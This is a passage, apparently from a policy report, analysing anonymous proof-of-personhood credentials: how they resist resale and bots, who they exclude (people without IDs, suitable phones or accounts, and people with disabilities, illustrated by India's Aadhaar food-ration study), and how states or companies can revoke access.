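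All three arrangements would still discourage comment spam. Ousat and colleagues found that 10,000 CAPTCHA solutions cost between $1 and $50, and even the cheapest entry in the table is ten times the top of that range. A spammer who loses an identity after a few posts would rarely earn back its price. But the site must be able to ban the identity, which it can do with a per-site pseudonym but not with Porcelli's current tokens.

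A shop that gives new customers a $5 discount needs one issuer and k = 1, because each fake customer then costs $10. The price falls to $1 with k = 10 and to as little as $2 with five issuers. If people rent out their credentials for 50 cents, none of these three arrangements protects the discount.

For an opinion poll on a news site, one issuer with k = 1 is probably enough, since few people would spend even $5,000 to distort it. Setting k to 10 would ruin the poll even without an attacker, because every reader could vote ten times. Using five issuers would give extra votes to people with more documents.

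None of these arrangements is safe for a binding vote over a large sum. If the vote decides how to spend $10 million, buying it for $100,000 is cheap. Having to recruit 10,000 people offers some protection, because one of them may report the scheme. But an attacker could hire through several operators, which is how Idena's network grew, and wouldn't have to deal with each person.

These prices are for use at one site, but a buyer who obtains a private key can use it everywhere. If they use each $10 credential at 100 sites, each identity costs 10 cents per site. Porcelli's tokens have a similar weakness, since a program can spend the same token once at every site that accepts tokens from its issuer. The sites could then link those visits, but a spammer may not care.

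### Asking the person to appear again

The most direct deterrent is to recheck that the enrolled person is present. A liveness check uses the phone's camera to tell a real face from a photo or generated video. It can also compare that face with the enrollment record, as World does for Zoom. A sold credential then stops working at the next check unless the seller helps.

Repeated checks don't stop people from selling a credential if they are willing to keep helping the buyer. Idena held regular sessions to test whether a person was present, and operators paid people to attend every one. Regular checks turn a single sale into an ongoing job, which raises the price but can also give operators steady work to organize. A check at the moment of an important action is more effective. If a poll checked Mara's face when she voted, a buyer would need her cooperation for that vote, though she could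 still agree to vote as instructed.

The check takes honest users' time and subjects them to more biometric processing. A 20-second check every week adds up to about 17 minutes a year, and a check on every page would make the web unusable. The check also has to run on a device the site can trust, since Minocha and colleagues passed Yoti's age check by replacing the camera image. It also conflicts with legitimate delegation, because an agent that buys a train ticket at night would have to wake the person it acts for to take the photo.

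### Making the seller risk something valuable

Another approach ties a credential to a secret that its owner would not want to give away, such as the key to a savings account. Durak, Marco and colleagues (2024) developed formal definitions and protocols for anonymous tokens that people can't transfer. In their scheme, the holder has to know an "insurance secret" to spend a token. If Mara's secret controls $500, she won't reveal it to someone paying her $10.

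Mara can keep her secret and still make a sale by helping the buyer spend the token. The protocol in *No Honor Among Crooks* (Kretzler and Li, 2025) makes this as risky as handing over the secret. A buyer who can spend the token with Mara's help can also steal her secret during the process, and she can't detect the theft. Kretzler and Li proved the protocol secure and tested an implementation.

The deterrent depends on the seller having something to lose, and someone with no savings has little to put at risk. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* considers the general idea of tying credentials to valuable secrets hard to implement. An operator like those on Idena could also set up each account with one of the operator's own secrets, so the hired person would risk nothing. To prevent that, the issuer would have to choose a secret that is valuable to the person and that nobody else can supply,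 such as the key to her official electronic identity.

That would make mistakes very harmful to honest users. Lending a token to an agent looks the same as renting it out, so a company that ran Mara's agent might be able to steal her secret, as a buyer could. Malware that got her phone to help with a single token might also steal the secret. The scheme is therefore better suited to people who use their credentials themselves than to people who delegate.

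### Exposing someone who exceeds the limit

*Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder threat. An issuer gives each user a "token dispenser", which can produce up to k unlinkable tokens. Each token belongs to a context, such as a particular site, and each context has a limit of N tokens, which is lower than k. Anyone who sees more than N tokens from the same dispenser in one context can work out the user's identity. The scheme generalizes the coins that reveal an owner who spends one twice.

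Suppose Mara's dispenser can produce 200 tokens, with a limit of three for the forum. If she lets a buyer use it and the buyer's bot opens a fourth session there, the forum learns her name, so she has to trust the buyer to keep an accurate count of sessions. But she can safely sell the three tokens one at a time. The method therefore makes it risky to hand over the whole dispenser but doesn't prevent small sales. It also enforces a limit at each site without the issuer having to count sessions there.

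An honest user faces the same danger from a fault in her software. If her phone and laptop shared a dispenser and lost contact with each other, each could produce two tokens for the forum, and those tokens together could reveal who she was. The design otherwise protects her well, because even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't link tokens that stay within the limits, though such an attacker could forge tokens. Kemmoe, Lysyanskaya and Nguyen (2026), in *Lattice-Based Rate-Limited Tokens in the Random Oracle Model*, build rate-limited tokens on lattice mathematics, which researchers expect to resist quantum computers.

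Porcelli notes that the Privacy Pass standard includes neither these tokens nor Kretzler and Li's, and that wallets would need new cryptographic functions before his design could use either.

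## Who is left out, and who can be cut off

Stricter checks against people registering twice usually also turn away more people who have never registered. Every scheme requires users to already have something, such as a state document, a recent phone, an Orb within reach or an established account. People without it are shut out, even if nobody intended that. Others lose access later, when a state revokes their credential or a company closes their account.

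### People without an official identity

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of who they are, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The figure was 850 million in 2021. Over half of the people without proof are children whose births nobody registered, so probably 400 million or fewer are adults. Nearly all adults in most regions have an ID, but only about 80% do in sub-Saharan Africa, and nine countries there are below 70%. In 12 developing countries men are significantly more likely than women to have one, and the gap in Niger is 20 percentage points.

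A paper ID card is of little use for proving something online. The World Bank estimates that 2.9 billion people had no access to a digital ID for online transactions in 2024, down from 3.3 billion in 2021. Even in the surveyed countries that have a digital ID system, only 32% of adults said they had a digital ID and 23% had used it. Ownership ranged from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey.

The EU wallet is designed to exclude people who live outside the EU, about 95% of the world's population. Porcelli lists them among the people his Clear Human Web excludes.

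Foreigners who live in the EU have better prospects. Under the PID rules that the European Commission adopted in 2024, a state can enroll someone using identity evidence that it recognizes but did not issue, such as a foreign passport. The state should check this evidence against an authoritative source, which for a refugee may be the government she fled.

Some states may also insist on a national ID card or passport. According to the AEPD's *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (V)*, this would exclude undocumented migrants, homeless people and anyone who has lost their documents. In Germany, people working on digital identity told the research group Caribou that wallet planners had given little attention to migrants' needs.

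### People without a suitable phone

The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, estimated in 2025 that about 3.4 billion people did not use the internet on a mobile device of their own. Having a phone isn't always enough, because EU rules require a wallet to keep its keys in tamper-resistant hardware, and the state's PID provider must check that it accepts that kind of wallet. Someone with an old phone, or an Android phone without Google's software, may be unable to get a PID even with a valid passport.

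The rules don't require the secure hardware to be inside the phone. A state could keep the keys in a data center instead, which would help people with cheaper phones. But the data center would take part every time someone showed a credential, so it could record when people used their wallets.

The wallet's technical blueprint allows several wallets on one device, so a couple who share a phone could each have their own. But a husband who controls the phone also controls when his wife can use her wallet. Allowing several wallets on one device also helps people collect extra pseudonyms.

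### People far from an Orb

World doesn't ask for documents, so it could include many people whom no state has registered, but so far it has reached few of them. More than 39 million people had joined its network by July 2026, but Orbs had verified only a little over 18 million, according to a press release carried by AAP (2026). The company that issued the release holds about 302 million Worldcoin tokens. The verified total is about one person in 450 worldwide. Axios cites a spring 2026 count of only about 1.1 million verified people in North America.

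The number of scanners limits how fast this can change. Fortune (2025) reported that 1,500 Orbs were in circulation in June 2025 and that Tools for Humanity planned to ship 12,000 more. If all 13,500 scanned 100 new people every day, enrolling another billion people would take about two years. Someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest Orb still might not go, and people in countries that have ordered World to stop scanning would have to travel abroad.

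People without a World ID lose little for now. According to the press release, there have been 475 million proofs since launch, or about 26 per verified person in three years. People without a World ID would lose more if large services began to require one.

### People without an established account

PACT relies on accounts and subscriptions that a visitor already has. The World Bank's 2025 Findex survey found that about 1.3 billion adults had no account with a bank or mobile money service. Most of them would struggle to pay for a subscription online. People who have money may still lack an account history. When someone replaces her old accounts to escape a stalker, a website has trouble telling her from a spammer who has just opened new ones.

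People who lack one of these things often lack others. In many developing countries, adults without an ID have trouble getting a mobile connection. In the World Bank's survey, about 41% of adults without an ID said they couldn't buy a SIM card. Without a SIM card they have no phone number, which many companies require to open an account.

### People with disabilities

CAPTCHAs already exclude some people. A blind visitor can't pick out the traffic lights in a set of photos, and if she is also deaf, she can't use the audio version either. Site operators who respond to better AI by making puzzles harder are likely to lose these visitors first. A credential could help such visitors a great deal, because they would pass one check at enrollment and then never see a puzzle.

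But enrollment can create a new barrier. An Orb can't scan an iris that is missing or badly damaged, and some people can't hold their head still or turn it on request for a face check. The AEPD warns that people who can't complete a biometric identity check could be shut out of every service that requires the wallet. The EU regulation requires that people with disabilities be able to use wallets on an equal basis with others, so states will need another way to enroll people who can't pass the usual biometric check.

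Some people also need someone else to use their credential for them. If a woman with dementia relies on her daughter to manage her phone, a website can't distinguish the daughter from someone who has rented the credential. A face check meant to prevent renting would also block the daughter.

### What happened when India required fingerprints for food

India's experience shows what can happen when people must pass a biometric check to get something they need. Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number that the Indian state links to a person's fingerprints and irises. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied its use in the country's largest welfare program, which supplies subsidized food.

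Under the new checks in the state of Jharkhand, a family member collecting grain at the shop had to touch a fingerprint reader, which compared the print with the national database. Some areas, chosen at random, received the checks earlier than others, so the economists could compare similar households with and without them. The experiment covered 15 million beneficiaries, according to a 2020 working paper version of the study.

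The working paper found that this check alone did not reduce theft from the program. The check could stop a stranger from collecting a family's ration, but it could not stop a shopkeeper from handing over 30 kilograms and recording 35. The average household spent slightly more time and money collecting its food. Households that had not registered an Aadhaar number with the program before the change lost 10% of their benefits.

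Theft fell later, when the state began using the electronic records to decide how much grain each shop should receive. If the records showed that a shop should have grain left over, the state sent less. But some of that grain was already gone, so families received less. In the 2025 version, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

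Between 2016 and 2018 Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to "ghost beneficiaries". A survey by the same economists found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire. Some of those households may have moved or had a second card, so some of the cancellations may have been correct.

The state presented the cancellations as a way to stop theft. In response to broader complaints about exclusion, India's identity authority told the Supreme Court in 2018 that a failed fingerprint check doesn't mean someone is refused benefits, because the law requires officials to offer another way to prove identity. The court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare that year. But the alternative helps only if the shopkeeper offers it, and it doesn't help a household whose card the state has cancelled.

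The stakes on the web are usually lower. A family that misses its ration may go hungry, while someone who can't open a recipe site can usually find another. A private key on a phone is also more reliable than a worn fingerprint scanned by a village reader with a poor connection. These differences would shrink if banks, employers and government offices all demanded the same credential.

In Jharkhand, the government saved money, while people who hadn't registered in time lost food. A website would probably benefit in a similar way, by having fewer bots while harming the people it no longer served.

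The harm would also be harder to measure. The economists could visit households because the state had lists of them, but a website that rejects a visitor without a token has no name or address to follow up. A person without a phone and a bot would look the same in its log, so the site could count the readers it lost as bots it had successfully blocked.

### How a state can cut someone off

Suppose Mara uses the Clear Human Web and refills her tokens on March 1, and on March 10 the state's provider revokes her PID. The European Commission's 2024 rules require a provider to do this in three situations:

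- Mara asks for it.
- Someone has revoked the attestation that vouches for her wallet.
- The case falls under a policy that the provider has written itself.

The policy must be public, but the rules don't limit what it may contain. The provider has to tell Mara within 24 hours and give its reasons in plain language. It can't reverse a revocation, so if it made a mistake it has to issue a new PID.

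The article on revocation doesn't provide for an appeal. Mara would have to rely on national law, for example by going to an administrative court, and on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

A state can also cut off her PID by revoking her wallet. Under the main regulation, it must be possible to revoke a wallet if the user requests it, the wallet's security has been compromised, or the user has died. Italia's *Wallet Instance Revocation*, part of Italy's technical documentation, also allows legal authorities or the supervisory body to start the process in cases of "proven illegal activities". Revocation makes sense if someone used the wallet to commit fraud, but much less sense for an unrelated offense, because it would also stop her from proving to a forum that she is a person.

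If the epoch lasts a month, the tokens Mara already has work until March 31, which gives her three weeks. If the state had revoked her PID on March 30, she would have had a day. If revocations were spread evenly over the month, people would have about two weeks on average, which is much shorter than most court cases. A longer epoch would give her more time, but it would also let a thief use stolen tokens for longer. The final version of Porcelli's design has no tokens she could keep using, so how long she kept access would depend on how recent a revocation list each site required.

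A token issuer can also cut her off by refusing to give her more tokens. It can judge her only by the pattern of her refills, unless the state runs the issuer and recognizes her PID. She could switch to another issuer that her sites accept, but not if the state revoked her PID, because every token issuer checks the same PID.

A security failure could cut off a whole country at once. If a breach makes a state's wallets unreliable, the regulation requires the state to suspend them without undue delay, and to withdraw them if it hasn't fixed the problem within three months. With monthly epochs, everyone's tokens would run out long before the three months were up. Suspension protects people from forged identities, but it does more harm as more sites depend on the wallet.

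### How a company can cut someone off

Under PACT, a company that closes Mara's account also stops vouching for her to other sites. EU law gives users of online platforms a way to complain about a suspended account, but the complaint goes to the platform that suspended it. Those other sites never knew which company had vouched for her, so they can't tell her why she has lost access.

Anonymity can make it harder to correct mistakes. If the forum bans Mara's per-site pseudonym, she can prove it is hers without giving her name, and a moderator can review her posts. But a PACT Moderator keeps no record connecting her hidden balance to what she did, so if it wrongly lowers the balance, she can't ask anyone to review the decision.

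### How each new way in creates extra identities

Accepting several issuers helps most when different people lack each kind of evidence. Suppose two issuers each can't reach 10% of people. Together they would leave out only 1% if the two exclusions were independent, but still 10% if the same people lacked both kinds of evidence. The SIM card figure suggests that the overlap can be large, so a new issuer does the most good if it relies on evidence excluded people already have.

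Many people without credentials know someone who could vouch for them in person. A shelter could vouch for a homeless person, and an aid agency could vouch for refugees it has already registered. But people who already have credentials can find someone to vouch for them too.

Suppose a town with 10,000 residents holds a poll, and 9,000 of them have a PID. The town opens an office that issues credentials to people whom someone vouches for, and it reaches 600 of the remaining 1,000. That leaves out only 400 people, but if 5% of the people with PIDs also get a credential there, 450 people can vote twice. That may be acceptable if the town is asking where to put a bench, but not if 200 votes could decide whether to close a school.

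The town could reserve the office for people without a PID, but applicants can't prove that they don't have one. The office could check the state's records for each applicant instead, but it would then have to identify people who may have no documents, some of whom may be afraid of the state.

Offline routes work well where a service already has staff and premises. A bank can examine documents at a branch, and a town can let people vote on paper if it crosses paper and online voters off the same list. The town would then learn who voted online, though it needn't learn how they voted.

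An offline route to a website is harder to offer. Public libraries could give visitors printed codes that work like tokens, and lend them computers to use the codes on. If the libraries asked for no identification, someone could visit ten of them and collect ten sets of codes. If they kept a list of names to prevent this, they would again exclude people without documents.

The simplest fallback is to keep today's checks for anyone without a credential. EU law may require something like this. A site that admitted only visitors with PID-based tokens would seem to break the rule against disadvantaging people who don't use the wallet, even if the site itself never contacted a wallet.

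But attackers will choose the cheapest way in. Suppose a site allows 600 pages per token and only 10 per solved CAPTCHA. At the prices Ousat and colleagues found, an attacker could still copy 100,000 pages for $50 or less, while an honest visitor without a credential would have to solve a CAPTCHA every 10 pages. A news site might accept that, but a poll couldn't, because the same $50 would buy 10,000 votes at one CAPTCHA each.
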